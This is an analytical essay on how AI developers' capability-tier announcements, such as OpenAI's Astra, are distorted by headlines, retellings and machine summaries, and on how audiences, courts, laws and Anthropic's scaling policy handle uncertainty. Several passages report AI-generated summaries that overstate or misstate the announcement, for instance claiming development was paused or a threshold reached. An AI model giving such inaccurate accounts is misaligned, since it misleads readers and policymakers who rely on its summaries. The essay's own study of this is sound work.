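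The coverage of Astra fits this research fairly well. OpenAI used "cannot rule out" twice in the body of its announcement, and most articles repeated the phrase. The announcement's title had no hedge, and neither did most headlines. One announcement is not enough to show that the title caused the headlines to omit the hedge, but a developer loses nothing by including it in the title as well.

The comparison with health research is limited because a university press release is based on a paper, and a researcher can check one against the other. When an AI developer announces a tier, its post is usually both the press release and the only public account of the evidence. If the developer exaggerates, journalists have nothing to compare the post with until the company publishes fuller test results.

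### What happens when people pass a warning on

Readers tell other people what they have read, and nobody checks these retellings against OpenAI's post. Moussaïd, Brighton and Gaissmaier (2015), in *The amplification of risk in experimental diffusion chains*, studied retelling in chains of ten people. The first person in each chain read about the benefits and harms of a controversial antibacterial chemical and then described it to the second, who described it to the third, and so on.

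The messages became shorter and less accurate as people passed them on, and they ended up quite different from one chain to another. People's impression of how risky the chemical was changed less than the facts did. Participants reshaped the message to fit what they already thought, and the reshaped message then influenced the next person. *Acute Stress Reduces the Social Amplification of Risk Perception* also describes this tendency to pass on what agrees with one's view of a risk and neglect the rest. In computer simulations of this process, Moussaïd and colleagues found that small initial biases grew more extreme, even when the original message contradicted them.

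When people pass a claim along a chain, they are likely to drop the hedge. If each person has an 80% chance of passing on "they couldn't rule it out", the phrase has a 51% chance of surviving three retellings and an 11% chance of surviving ten. The impression that a new AI model is dangerous at hacking can survive without the exact wording. Correcting the message later may not help much. In another chain experiment, on subjects such as nuclear power and food additives, showing people the original information again did not reduce the bias.

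Most news coverage of Astra was one step from the source, because many journalists quoted OpenAI's post directly and linked to it. This is probably an important reason the articles kept the hedge so well. Talk among friends and on social media, where people respond to a headline or to someone else's comment, is closer to the chains that Moussaïd and colleagues tested. But their experiment used small groups and spoken messages about a chemical, and nobody has shown that a claim about an AI tier degrades at the same rate.

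The hedge also appears intact on at least one lawmaker's website. Ted Lieu, a US congressman who supports a bill that would require AI companies to be able to shut down their models, has a news story about Astra on his site. *OpenAI tightens controls on its new model over cybersecurity risks* (2026) keeps both "could not rule out" and "some 'internal activities'".

### Machine summaries

Some retellings of the Astra announcement were AI-generated, and their quality varied. The Straits Times puts one such summary above its Bloomberg story. The summary keeps the detail that OpenAI paused only "some work", which the human-edited share title may have dropped for lack of space. But it turns the doubt about Astra's ability into a milder statement that Astra's abilities "may identify and create zero-day exploits".

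The Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD) keeps a database of AI incidents for policymakers. Its entry *OpenAI Pauses Astra AI Model Over Autonomous Cyberattack Risks* (2026), which the site labels as AI-generated, states that OpenAI "has paused development" of Astra and will add controls "before any further development or release". Both statements are wrong, since OpenAI paused only the work that did not meet the new controls. The entry also cites "internal and external assessments", but OpenAI had mentioned internal evaluations and "expert assessments" without saying whether the experts were outsiders. The entry correctly files Astra as a "hazard" and not an "incident", because no harm had occurred. The site warns that its entries do not represent the OECD's official views, but a researcher who downloads the data may never see that warning.

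The most distorted account came from Forkast, a site that covers the "agentic economy", and it combined all three changes that the headlines made separately. Park (2026) reported in *OpenAI's Astra hit a wall its own safety system built* that Astra "had reached" the Critical threshold and that OpenAI was "shelving a multi-billion dollar asset". OpenAI released the model 23 days later. The byline calls Park a "Forkast mind", and the site advertises "12 minds reporting", so a machine probably wrote the article.

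In *Generalization bias in large language model summarization of scientific research*, Peters and Chin-Yee (2025) compared 4,900 summaries from ten language models with the original scientific texts. They looked for conclusions broader than the originals supported, such as a result about the patients in one study restated as a claim about patients in general. Most of the models overgeneralised even when asked for accuracy. DeepSeek, ChatGPT-4o and LLaMA 3.3 70B did so in 26–73% of cases.

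Peters and Chin-Yee also compared the models' summaries with summaries by people. They report that the models were nearly five times as likely to overgeneralise, based on an odds ratio of 4.85. But an odds ratio exaggerates the difference in likelihood when the event is common. If 10% of the human summaries overgeneralised, the odds would be 1 to 9. Multiplying by 4.85 gives odds of 4.85 to 9, a probability of 35%, which is 3.5 times as high. If 40% of the human summaries overgeneralised, the figure for the models would be 76%, less than twice as high.

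The ten models date from early 2025 or before, and companies have since replaced them with much more capable ones. The result for ChatGPT-4o is therefore weak evidence about how a model such as GPT-6 Astra would summarise the same text. Greater capability does not guarantee better summaries, however, since the newer models among the ten tended to overgeneralise more than the older ones.

Overgeneralising a finding applies it to more cases, while dropping "cannot rule out" makes it sound more certain. Peters and Chin-Yee measured overgeneralising, which is closer to the OECD entry's change from "some work" to "development". A model that makes one error may well make the other, but their test does not show this.

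### Which losses the evidence supports

The best-supported claim is that news reports share the strengths and weaknesses of the announcements they are based on. The evidence comes from hundreds of press releases, and the randomised trial also supports the claim, although its strictest comparison found only a small effect. Developers therefore have some control over how the public hears about a tier.

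It is much less certain that reporters themselves remove hedges. Pei and Jurgens's large comparison and the small Astra sample are both evidence against this for the text of articles. It is plausible for headlines, since the careless headlines about Astra and ChatGPT Agent ran above more careful articles, but those are a few examples from two announcements by the same company.

No study in this literature has measured how often journalists describe a capability tier as a "risk", or a partial pause as a complete one. The Astra coverage shows that both happen, even at outlets that reported the hedge correctly. The change from capability to risk deserves the most attention, because it continued after OpenAI had settled the question of ability, and because few journalists or readers would notice it. "Critical risk" sounds like an ordinary paraphrase of "Critical capability", whereas a missing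 hedge is easier to spot by checking the sentence against the original.

Researchers could measure how common these changes are without much difficulty. They could collect every report of several tier announcements, then have people who had not seen the original posts rate what each headline and article claimed about ability, risk and the developer's response. It would be important to include announcements about models that later turned out to fall short of the tier, because Astra's promotion to Critical made careless headlines seem more accurate than they were.

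## Whether audiences reward certainty

Writers who drop a hedge may be giving readers the plain yes or no they want. If so, a developer that admits doubt will lose trust to one that doesn't. Press releases with caveats do not seem to get less news coverage, but that shows only what editors accept. Experiments on readers and listeners have mixed results. People favour confident advisers, mostly when they can't check the advice, but they trust statisticians only slightly less for giving a range.

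### How a reward can produce a yes or no

Suppose a forecaster thinks an event is 70% likely, and her audience gives her a score equal to the probability she assigned to whatever then happened. If she reports 70%, she scores 0.7 when the event happens and 0.3 when it doesn't, so she can expect

0.7 × 0.7 + 0.3 × 0.3 = 0.58.

If she reports 100%, she scores 1 when the event happens and 0 when it doesn't, so her expected score is 0.70. That is the highest expected score she can get, even though she isn't certain the event will happen.

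Now suppose the audience penalises her by the square of her error. The error is the gap between her report and the outcome, which counts as 1 if the event happens and 0 if it doesn't. If she reports a probability q, she can expect a penalty of

0.7 × (1 − q)² + 0.3 × q² = (q − 0.7)² + 0.21.

This is smallest when q is 0.7, so she does best by reporting what she believes.

| Report | Expected plain score (higher is better) | Expected squared penalty (lower is better) |
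|---|---|---|
| 50% | 0.50 | 0.25 |
| 70% | 0.58 | 0.21 |
| 90% | 0.66 | 0.25 |
| 100% | 0.70 | 0.30 |

The squared penalty is much harder on confident mistakes. With the plain score, raising a forecast from 70% to 100% gains 0.30 if the event happens and loses 0.30 if it doesn't, and the event is more likely to happen than not. The same change lowers the squared penalty by only 0.09 if the event happens but raises it by 0.51 if it doesn't.

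The plain score can reward reassurance as well as alarm. A developer that thinks a model is 10% likely to have a dangerous ability can expect a score of 0.82 if it reports 10%, and 0.90 if it says the model lacks the ability. An audience that scored this way would push forecasters to dismiss every danger they consider less likely than not.

Audiences seem lenient about large errors. INFORMS's *People Care More About Being Right Than Avoiding Mistakes, New Study Finds* (2026) describes 16 studies by Berkeley Dietvorst of the University of Chicago. People's satisfaction with a prediction dropped sharply when it went from exactly right to slightly wrong, and much less as the error grew further. They often preferred the prediction most likely to be exactly right over the one with the smallest expected error.

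Suppose there is a 40% chance of no serious AI incidents next year, a 30% chance of five and a 30% chance of ten. A forecast of five would miss by 3.5 incidents on average, and a forecast of zero by 4.5. But the forecast of zero is most likely to be exactly right, so Dietvorst's participants would probably have preferred it.

### Advisers who sound sure

The classic evidence that people reward confidence comes from Price and Stone's *Intuitive evaluation of likelihood judgment producers* (2004). College students evaluated two fictional financial advisers, who each judged how likely several stocks were to rise. One was reasonably well calibrated and the other was overconfident. In all three experiments, the students tended to prefer the overconfident adviser.

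The students took confidence as a sign of knowledge. In the third experiment, an adviser's confidence also affected how many correct calls they thought the adviser had made. A call counted as correct if it was on the right side of 50%, so if a stock rose, forecasts of 60% and 95% were both correct. The students were therefore partly rewarding accuracy that they had only inferred from the adviser's confidence.

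Advisers respond to audiences' preference for certainty. In *Competing to Be Certain (But Wrong)*, Radzevick and Moore (2011) ran experiments in which advisers tried to sell their advice. The advisers were overconfident, which helped them sell it. They became more overconfident when competing with other sellers than when each was paired with one customer. This happened even when some advisers were better than others.

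Overconfidence should stop paying once customers can see the mistakes. Sah, Moore and MacCoun (2013), in *Cheap talk and credibility*, tested this with 184 people, mostly students, who guessed strangers' weights from photographs. Each person got advice from a fictional adviser who was either about 95% or about 30% confident, and who was either right or wrong about all of the first five photographs. The participants saw the true weight after each of those guesses. At the end, they rated the adviser's credibility:

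| Adviser | About 95% confident | About 30% confident |
|---|---|---|
| Right every time | 4.00 | 3.67 |
| Wrong every time | 2.23 | 2.84 |

Confidence helped the accurate adviser slightly and hurt the inaccurate one by a larger amount. It had no detectable effect on how far people moved their guesses towards the advice. That shift depended mainly on whether the adviser had been right.

A second experiment, with 377 people, varied whether participants could check the advice. When they could not, they moved 93% of the way towards a confident adviser's estimate and 60% of the way towards an unconfident one's, and the adviser's accuracy made no difference.

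Other participants could pay to learn whether the adviser had been right. This cost one lottery ticket per photograph, and a perfect guess earned only two. They bought the information 22% of the time. People with an unconfident adviser bought it an average of 1.6 times out of five, compared with 0.6 times for people with a confident one. Confidence therefore discouraged the checking that would have shown it was unjustified. Checking confident advisers less often would make sense if they usually knew more, but Sah and colleagues had made confidence unrelated to accuracy.

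The participants may also have had a reason to exaggerate their own guesses. According to a footnote, they earned 2p tickets, where p was the probability they gave the correct weight band, minus the squares of the probabilities they gave the other bands. Someone who thought one band 70% likely and another 30% likely would expect 0.95 tickets for reporting those probabilities and 1.10 for claiming to be certain of the likelier band. The standard version of the rule also subtracts the square for the correct band, so honest reports have the highest expected reward. The footnote may misdescribe the rule, and every group had the same one, so it can't explain the differences between advisers. But the rule as described shows that a reward intended to encourage honest probabilities can encourage certainty instead.

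Readers of AI risk reports mostly can't check whether a risk is "low", because there have been no catastrophes to test that claim against and few outsiders see the internal reports that METR's reviewers used.

### Uncertain advice and unsure advisers

An adviser can express uncertainty in two ways. She can describe her own state of mind ("I'm not sure what will happen") or give the odds of an event ("there is a 70% chance of rain"). She can state the odds with complete confidence, but most older experiments did not separate the two kinds of uncertainty.

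*Do People Inherently Dislike Uncertain Advice?* (Gaertig and Simmons, 2018) reports 11 studies with 4,806 participants. Participants received advice about an uncertain event, made a forecast, and then rated the advice or chose between two advisers. As in earlier research, they rated confident advisers higher than advisers who said they were "not sure". But they did not rate advisers lower for giving a range of outcomes, giving a numerical probability, or saying that one event was "more likely" than another. When choosing between two advisers, they were more likely to pick the one who gave uncertain advice than the one who gave certain advice.

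Chicago Booth's *Why Uncertain Advice Might Be Better Than Overconfidence* reports one exception. People disliked it when an adviser who seemed confident added "probably". The word may have sounded like backing down, whereas a percentage or a range adds information.

These results are hard to reconcile fully with Price and Stone's, where both advisers gave probabilities and the students still preferred the more extreme ones. One possible explanation is that people accept an uncertain forecast when the event is obviously uncertain, but still take a forecast of 95% as a sign of greater knowledge than one of 60%. The later work is much larger and is better evidence on whether people reject uncertainty itself.

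"We cannot rule out that the model has this ability" is closer to "I'm not sure" than to "there is a 10% chance". If Gaertig and Simmons's results apply here, audiences would think somewhat less of a developer for saying it cannot rule something out, but not for stating a probability.

### Ranges, vague doubt and trust

A developer also needs people to trust it after they have read about its doubts. The main experiments on this are by van der Bles, van der Linden and colleagues (2020), in *The effects of communicating uncertainty on public trust in facts and numbers*. In the first, 1,122 people read a short text about unemployment in the UK, tigers in India or global warming. Some saw only an estimate, such as 1,484,000 unemployed people. Others also saw a range, and a third group read that there was "some uncertainty" and that the figure "could be somewhat higher or lower". These are the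 average ratings across the three topics, on a seven-point scale:

| Text | Trust in the number | Trust in the report's writers |
|---|---|---|
| Estimate only | 4.52 | 4.55 |
| Estimate and range | 4.31 | 4.58 |
| Estimate and a verbal statement of uncertainty | 3.51 | 4.19 |

The range made people see the number as less certain without significantly reducing their trust in the number or its source. The verbal statement reduced trust in both. Van der Bles and colleagues acknowledge that it is reasonable to lose some trust in an uncertain number, so trust in the source is the better test of whether audiences penalize honesty about uncertainty.

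Across all four online experiments, the verbal statement lowered trust in the source by 0.21 standard deviations. If trust follows a bell curve, then about 56% of the time a random person who saw only the estimate would trust the source more than a random person who read the statement, compared with 50% if the statement had no effect. The range had almost no effect on trust.

The team then ran an experiment on the BBC News website in October 2019, with 1,531 readers of a real article about unemployment. Some readers saw a rate of "3.9%", some saw "an estimated 3.9%", and some saw the estimate followed by "between 3.7% and 4.1%". None of the versions changed trust in the figure, the statisticians or the journalist. The word "estimated" did not make readers see the number as significantly less certain, so a writer who relies on it may keep readers' trust only because they don't notice the hedge.

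The same inattention may partly explain why ranges succeed. In another experiment, van der Bles and colleagues halved or doubled the width of the range, which hardly changed how uncertain people thought the number was.

Kerr, van der Bles and colleagues repeated the test with 10,519 people in 12 countries early in the COVID-19 pandemic (*The effects of communicating uncertainty around statistics, on public trust*, 2023). Participants read that about 17% of people aged 70–80 who caught the virus needed hospital care. Adding "range between 10% and 34%" lowered trust in the number by 0.15 points out of seven and had no significant effect on trust in its source. A verbal statement of uncertainty lowered trust in the number by 0.26 points and trust in the source by 0.12. These effects are small, and only a very large survey could detect some of them.

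Kerr and colleagues also asked 2,309 people in the UK about daily COVID deaths, using either the past week's figure or a forecast for the next week. The forecasts are relevant to AI because developers' warnings are mostly about the future. People who saw no uncertainty statement thought the forecast was less certain than the past week's figure, but trusted it as much. Neither a range nor a verbal statement of uncertainty affected trust in the source. However, people who saw a range thought the number was no more uncertain than people who saw none did, so the result for ranges is weak evidence that people still trust a source when they notice its uncertainty.

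The average effect is also small in the wider research. *The impact of uncertainty communication on trust in its sources* (Dries, Schneider and colleagues, 2026) combined 28 studies and found no overall effect. In 23 of them, stating uncertainty made no detectable difference to trust in the source. The result was the same for the seven studies without major design flaws. But most of the 28 used invented situations with no real communicator, and some comparison texts claimed certainty while others only left the uncertainty out.

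The effect of uncertainty on credibility depends on the kind of uncertainty. Guo, Liu and Chen (2025), in *A Meta-Analysis Synthesizing the Effects of Three Uncertainty Types in Science Communication*, found that admitting gaps in knowledge raised credibility very slightly (0.09 standard deviations), while reporting disagreement among scientists lowered it by a similar amount (0.12). An earlier review, *A Review of the Effects of Uncertainty in Public Science Communication*, found no study in which disagreement had a positive effect, and none in which error ranges or probabilities had a negative one. AI developers, their reviewers and their critics often disagree in public, and this may harm their credibility more than any error range they publish.

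*Alternative Presentations of Overall and Statistical Uncertainty* reports later trials that were less favourable to ranges. Participants read about research on whether wearing glasses protects against COVID-19. In Norway, adding a margin of error to a plain-language summary made the information seem less trustworthy. The drop was much smaller in the US and not statistically significant. Stating the uncertainty also made people less likely to say they would wear glasses, which is a sensible response to weak evidence but disappointing for a health agency that wants to change behaviour.

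### What officials do with uncertainty

Officials might be a more demanding audience than the public, because they have to turn advice into a decision. *The Lure of Incredible Certitude*, by the economist Charles Manski, criticises economists for routinely giving officials exact predictions of what a policy will do and rarely expressing uncertainty. These predictions often rest on unsupported assumptions and limited data, so Manski calls their certainty "incredible", meaning not believable. He proposes that analysts instead report the range of results that follows from assumptions they can defend. Stronger assumptions narrow the range, so readers can see how much of the apparent precision comes from the assumptions.

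Manski's criticism shows that analysts supply false certainty, but not that officials demand it. The closest experimental evidence comes from *How Do Policymakers Update Their Beliefs?* (Vivalt and Coville, 2023). Vivalt and Coville worked with the World Bank and the Inter-American Development Bank, and compared policymakers with researchers and with practitioners, who work on policy without making it. At the start, the policymakers expected better results from development programmes than the other groups did and were more certain of their expectations, although they said they knew less about the programmes.

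Vivalt and Coville then showed the participants results from studies of the programmes. Participants changed their minds more in response to good news than bad, and were relatively insensitive to confidence intervals, the ranges that show how precise a result is. Suppose one study finds that a programme raises school attendance by 5 points, give or take 1, and another finds 5 points, give or take 10. The second programme might well have reduced attendance. Someone who ignores the intervals would be equally encouraged by both results.

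Officials who overlook an interval neither punish nor reward the analyst for reporting it, so the work of estimating it is wasted. This problem differs from a preference for certainty and resembles the public's indifference to whether a range was narrow or wide.

Officials do notice some signs of quality. Nakajima (2021) asked education policymakers in US states and districts to choose between research studies. They preferred larger studies and studies from places like their own, but had no preference between experiments and observational research. Larger studies usually give more precise results, so these officials valued one source of certainty. But they seemed to overlook that experiments usually give much better evidence that a policy caused the result.

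Evidence on officials is still limited. The People Lab's *What policymakers want* (2026) says "we know surprisingly little" about how policymakers trade off different features of research. *Analytic Confidence and Political Decision-Making* notes that political scientists have said relatively little about analytic confidence, meaning how sound a basis analysts believe they have for a judgment.

Officials can also want certainty to help them persuade others. *Communicating uncertainty about facts, numbers and science* (van der Bles, van der Linden and colleagues, 2019) describes the British government's 2002 dossier on Iraq's weapons of mass destruction. An official inquiry, the Butler Review, found no deliberate distortion but concluded that the dossier had not made the intelligence committee's warnings about its evidence clear enough. The committee had tried to give a dispassionate assessment,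 while the government wanted a document that would help it argue for its policy. After the invasion, investigators found no active weapons of mass destruction. Ministers had less use for doubt once they were trying to persuade the public, but the episode does not show that they were unable to handle it.

### When a warning or a reassurance seems wrong

A single outcome can't show that a 10% forecast was wrong, but people often treat it as if it could. They also judge forecasts by their wording. *Framing effect in evaluation of others' predictions* reports seven experiments in which people thought a forecast more accurate when it gave the probability of what then happened. On a dry day, "a 30% chance of dry weather" would seem more accurate than "a 70% chance of rain", although they are the same forecast. The effect persisted among people who had seen both versions and agreed that they were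 equivalent.

By the same logic, a developer that thinks there is a 10% chance that a model has an ability will look wiser for writing "we cannot rule it out" if the model turns out to have it, and for writing "unlikely" if it doesn't. A developer that fears missing a danger more than raising a false alarm has a reason to choose "cannot rule out", whatever its estimate.

A false alarm is hard to recognise when the warning gave a low probability. Suppose a forecaster warns of a series of unrelated events, giving each a 10% chance. Even if every figure is right, the chance that none of the first ten happens is 0.9¹⁰, or 35%. The chance of an unbroken run of non-events doesn't fall below one in 20 until the run reaches 29 warnings. If each event has a one in 1,000 chance, it takes almost 3,000. An audience that loses patience after three or four such warnings therefore has very little evidence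 about the forecaster's accuracy.

Safeguards make the record even harder to interpret. If a developer applies extra protection and no attack follows, the protection may have stopped one, or nobody may have tried. The public sees the same thing in both cases, so a successful precaution can look like a false alarm.

The experiments on trust mostly concern reassurances that later prove wrong. In *When evidence changes*, by Dries, McDowell and colleagues, 800 people read an invented announcement that a new COVID-19 vaccine had no link with inflammation of the heart muscle. New evidence then overturned that finding. The health authority lost less trust if it had stated its uncertainty at the start. *Uncertainty communication, trust and health promotion* describes a similar result by Batteux and colleagues. When a vaccine proved less effective than a government representative had said, trust in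 the representative generally fell, but less among people whose first message had conveyed uncertainty.

In both experiments, the speaker gave good news that turned out to be overstated, so the experiments are direct evidence about a developer that wrongly calls a model safe. They are weaker evidence about a developer that warns of a danger that never appears. Stating uncertainty should help there too, since a developer that said the danger might not appear wasn't wrong if it doesn't. But people may resent the burden of a needless precaution in a way that they don't resent an overturned finding.

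### Which audiences reward certainty, and when

Audiences reward certainty most when they are choosing whom to follow, can't check the advice, and have several confident rivals to choose from. Much public argument about AI meets these conditions, including argument between commentators who are sure of catastrophe and commentators who are sure it is nonsense. Official statistics meet them much less well, because readers are not choosing between competing unemployment figures, and the penalty for uncertainty in those statistics is close to zero.

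Temperament also matters, though the evidence conflicts. Palmeira and Heath (2025), in *When less confident forecasts signal more expertise*, found that reflective thinkers saw moderately confident advisers as more expert than highly confident ones. The difference disappeared when the situation left little room for doubt. Yet in Price and Stone's third experiment, the students who most enjoyed thinking hard seemed, if anything, to favor the overconfident adviser more than other students did. The results may conflict because enjoying thought and questioning one's first impression are different traits. Neither result justifies assuming that an educated audience will prefer hedged claims.

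Prior beliefs may matter more for AI than for most subjects. Dries, McDowell and colleagues (2025), in *The effect of uncertainty communication on public trust depends on belief–evidence consistency*, expected uncertainty to reduce trust most when the evidence supports what people already think. If they are right, a reader convinced that AI is dangerous would trust a developer less for hedging a warning, while a sceptic would not. In their 2020 experiments, van der Bles and colleagues found no such pattern for immigration statistics. People's attitudes affected how much they trusted the figures but not how they reacted to the uncertainty.

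The public's tolerance for uncertainty does not fully extend to developers' usual wording. "Cannot rule out" and "substantial uncertainty" resemble the unquantified statements that slightly reduced trust in several of these experiments, and neither phrase includes a numeric range, which mostly did not reduce trust. But the loss was small, and absent in some of the experiments, so fear of losing the audience's trust is a poor reason for a developer to turn a graded judgment into a yes or no.

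A developer may have a stronger reason to overstate its certainty if it expects never to be corrected. If it privately puts the chance of a catastrophe at one in 1,000 but tells the public there is no risk, then by its own estimate there is a 999 in 1,000 chance that it will appear to have been right. In all the experiments where overconfidence backfired, people could see the mistake.

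## How laws and company policies turn degrees into triggers

A regulator has to decide whether a duty applies, such as filing a safety report, even if the risk is a matter of degree, such as a 60% chance that a company's model is dangerous. Any rule based on a graded quantity therefore needs a cut-off, and it will treat two nearly identical cases differently if they fall on opposite sides of it.

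Cut-offs of this kind are reasonable, as speed limits are, because lawmakers need a number that people can follow and police can check. A motorist driving at 71 miles an hour where the limit is 70 is breaking the law, but is hardly more likely to crash than one driving at 69, so it would be a mistake to conclude from the limit that danger begins at 70.

### Where the AI laws draw their lines

Rules for advanced AI in California, New York and the European Union draw on the companies' own safety frameworks, according to *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, a commentary by Williams and Freund for the research organisation GovAI. For New York's law, the RAISE Act, the table gives the version that the legislature passed in June 2025, without the major amendments that the governor agreed to before signing it.

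| Rules | Which models or developers | Harm named | Role of developers' own scales |
|---|---|---|---|
| California, SB 53 | Training used more than 10²⁶ computing operations; the heaviest duties need annual revenue above $500 million | More than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or over $1 billion in damage, from one incident | Large developers must publish their thresholds and follow their own framework |
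| New York, RAISE Act (June 2025 version) | More than 10²⁶ operations and over $100 million in computing costs | At least 100 deaths or serious injuries, or $1 billion in damage | Developers write their own safety protocol, but may not release a model that creates an "unreasonable risk" |
| EU AI Act and its code of practice | The Act presumes "systemic risk" above 10²⁵ operations | No figure | Companies that sign the code define measurable tiers, including at least one that the model has not reached |

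A model trained with 5 × 10²⁵ operations would be at half of California's threshold and five times the EU's. It would be equally dangerous in both places, so at least one of these thresholds does not mark the point where danger begins, and probably neither does. Lawmakers chose computing power largely because developers can count it before anyone has tested the model. The EU lets a developer argue that its model is an exception.

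These laws assign duties based on countable quantities and leave developers to do most of the grading of danger. In California, a large developer that breaks its own framework can face a penalty of up to $1 million per violation, so a tier that a company invented can become legally binding. This gives companies a reason to keep their thresholds vague, since that makes them harder to violate.

The New York bill would have gone further by banning releases that posed an "unreasonable risk." The amendments dropped that ban and brought the law close to California's, with duties to publish safety protocols and report incidents. Officials still have to decide whether a company has published and reported, but that is much easier than deciding whether a risk is unreasonable.

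California's definition of "catastrophic risk" sets numerical thresholds for severity but requires only that the likelihood be "material". An attack that killed 60 people would be severe enough, whereas OpenAI's definition of "severe harm" starts at thousands of people. Anthropic says it uses "catastrophic risk" in its "plain meaning" and deals with legal definitions in separate documents. A company could therefore call a model's catastrophic risk low under its own policy without having assessed whether the risk meets California's definition.

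### "More likely than not"

Courts routinely have to turn degrees of belief into verdicts. In a US civil case, the claimant generally has to show that their claim is "more likely than not" true, meaning more than 50% probable. *Climate scientists set the bar of proof too high* (Lloyd, Oreskes and colleagues, 2021) argues that climate scientists hold themselves to a much stricter standard, often 90% or 95%. People harmed by climate change could then lose a case because experts would not state a conclusion the court would have accepted.

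One way to see where a 50% standard comes from is to compare the two possible errors. Let a be the harm done by wrongly accepting a claim, b the harm done by wrongly rejecting it, and p the probability that the claim is true. Accepting it does less harm on average when

p × b > (1 − p) × a, which is the same as p > a/(a + b).

If the two errors are equally bad, the cut-off is 50%. If convicting an innocent person is 19 times as bad as acquitting a guilty one, the cut-off is 95%. If failing to protect against a dangerous model is 19 times as bad as restricting a harmless one, the cut-off is 5%, as in the earlier example of precautionary classification.

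Civil courts use the same cut-off for every case. Lloyd and colleagues quote a British ruling from 2008 that the seriousness of the consequences should make no difference to the standard of proof. A developer applying a tier as a precaution, however, acts on weaker evidence when the possible harm is worse. A court could therefore find it unproven that a model had a dangerous ability even if the developer was right to put the model in the High tier.

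The choice of standard can change what scientists report. Lloyd and colleagues describe a study of tropical cyclones by Knutson and others. At the conventional standard, the researchers had low confidence that human influence had affected cyclone intensity in any ocean basin. At the standard of more than 50%, ten of the 11 authors concluded that the strongest cyclones had become detectably more intense worldwide since the early 1980s, and eight concluded that human activity had contributed. The questions differ slightly, since the first is about individual basins and the second about a global average, but the second set of conclusions did not require new data.

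Courts may also need a cut-off for causation. In some US cases, claimants have met the standard by showing that the defendant's conduct at least doubled the risk of the harm. Suppose 10 people in a town would normally get an illness, but 20 get it after a chemical leak. The leak caused about half of the cases, so there is a 50% chance that it caused any given patient's illness. With 19 cases, the chance would be 9/19, or 47%, and with 21 it would be 11/21, or 52%. A court that relied on this figure alone would compensate nobody if there were 19 cases and everybody if there were 21, although the leak would have done almost the same damage.

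Lloyd and colleagues want the IPCC to routinely use "more likely than not", which its guidance has reserved for limited circumstances since 2010. They point out that the phrase's everyday meaning matches its technical one, unlike that of "very likely". They accept that a lower standard produces more false positives, but they are not asking for weaker research. They suggest that scientists report what the evidence supports at several standards, so that courts and policymakers can use the one they need.

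AI developers' announcements often don't give a court enough information to apply any standard of proof. The phrase "cannot rule out" is true at a probability of 6% and at 60%, but only 60% would meet a civil court's 50% standard. That standard would still be a poor guide to when a developer should add safeguards, because it treats adding unnecessary safeguards and omitting necessary ones as equally bad. Lloyd and colleagues themselves say that the right standard depends on the decision, and that an immediate or grave threat can justify acting on less evidence.

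### A promise to pause, with a footnote

Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy attached more drastic consequences to its thresholds than any of these laws did. In the May 2025 version, Anthropic called the policy "a public commitment not to train or deploy" models capable of catastrophic harm without measures to keep the risk acceptable. If a model needed the ASL-3 safeguards and they were not ready, the company would use interim measures that gave the same assurance. If that was impossible, it would withdraw the model from use or, if the problem was security, delete its weights (the numbers that make it work). It would also pause the training of any model at least as capable until the security measures were in place.

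A footnote made this promise about catastrophe conditional. If another developer passed a threshold, or was about to, without equivalent safeguards, Anthropic "might decide to lower" its own safeguards because it would then be adding little to the danger. It would also acknowledge the overall risk and press the US government to regulate. The footnote appeared in a paragraph on how the company approves policy changes, where few people would look for such an exception.

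Williams and Freund report that the original 2023 policy allowed Anthropic to loosen its restrictions only in an "extreme emergency", such as a clearly bad actor heading recklessly towards a global catastrophe. The second version also widened this exception to cover any competitor that passed a threshold without equivalent protection.

Many readers nevertheless thought the promise was binding, and Williams and Freund say Anthropic failed to correct them. These readers overlooked a condition, much as headline writers drop a probability when they turn "may" into "does". Anthropic bears much of the responsibility, because it put the commitment in the first sentence of the policy and the exception in the seventeenth footnote.

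### When declaring a threshold is expensive

A promise to pause also gives a developer a reason not to admit that it has reached a threshold. Williams and Freund report that Anthropic made this argument about its own old policy. If reaching a threshold could trigger very costly safeguards or even a halt, the company would benefit from concluding that it had not reached one.

The earlier cost rule shows how strong this effect could be. Safeguards costing 1 and an expected loss of 20 gave a cut-off of 5%. If declaring the tier also forces a pause costing another 9, the total cost is 10 and the cut-off rises to 50%. With the same evidence, a developer that thinks its model is 20% likely to have the dangerous ability would declare the tier in the first case but not in the second.

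A policy that puts a model in a risk tier only if it is at least 50% likely to have a dangerous ability may look stricter than one with a 5% cut-off, but a model's absence from the tier would be less reassuring. If many models' probabilities of having the ability were spread evenly from 0 to 100%, those below the 5% cut-off would be 2.5% likely to have it on average. Those below the 50% cut-off would be 25% likely, or ten times as likely.

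Anthropic's record is consistent with this but doesn't prove it. The company applied the ASL-3 safeguards to Claude Opus 4 early, when they were ready and needed a moderate amount of computing power. In February 2026, it hesitantly concluded that Claude Opus 4.6 had not reached the threshold for automating the work of an entry-level researcher. Two weeks later, it removed that threshold in a new version of the policy.

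An honest judgment on a close case would look the same to outsiders. Crossing the threshold would also have required Anthropic to explain the risks from misaligned models and how it had reduced them. Anthropic published a sabotage risk report on Opus 4.6 anyway, because it had promised such reports for its most capable models and did not want to rely only on its subjective assessment. Outsiders therefore got much of the information they would have received if Anthropic had declared the threshold crossed.

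### What replaced the promise

Version 3.0 of the policy took effect on 24 February 2026. Anthropic explained that the overall danger depends on what every leading developer does. If one paused to install safeguards while others continued, the developers with the weakest protections would set the pace of development, and the one that paused would lose its ability to do safety research. Anthropic said this situation had "not yet arisen" but looked likely enough to prepare for.

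The new policy separates what Anthropic plans to do regardless of what its competitors do from what it recommends for the whole industry. For example, Anthropic plans to keep its ASL-3 protections, but it now only recommends security strong enough to stop states from stealing a model.

| Question | Version 2.2 (May 2025) | Version 3.0 (February 2026) |
|---|---|---|
| What if the required safeguards are not ready? | Interim measures, then withdrawal and a pause in training | No general promise to pause |
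| When do competitors matter? | Anthropic may lower its safeguards if theirs are weaker | Anthropic will delay if it has a clear lead, or if all its close competitors can show strong safety |
| What about more capable future models? | A higher level, ASL-4, mostly still undefined | No higher ASL levels; developers should make a "strong argument" that the risk is contained |
| What does the public learn about risk? | Summaries of reports on capabilities and safeguards | A Risk Report every three to six months, with an assessment of overall risk |

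In the second row, both versions let competitors' behaviour affect Anthropic's, but they differ when nobody can tell how careful the competitors are. Under the old version, Anthropic's safeguards stayed in place unless it concluded that a rival's were weaker. Under the new one, Anthropic proceeds unless it has clear evidence of a lead or strong evidence that its rivals are careful. Anthropic concedes that it will often lack the information to know whether either condition applies. In those cases, the old policy would have kept the stronger protection, which the new one does not require.

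In April, Anthropic added a sentence saying that it remains free to pause whenever it thinks a pause is appropriate, which it acknowledged was already true. Outsiders can't use that sentence to hold the company to a pause, because it allows one without requiring it.

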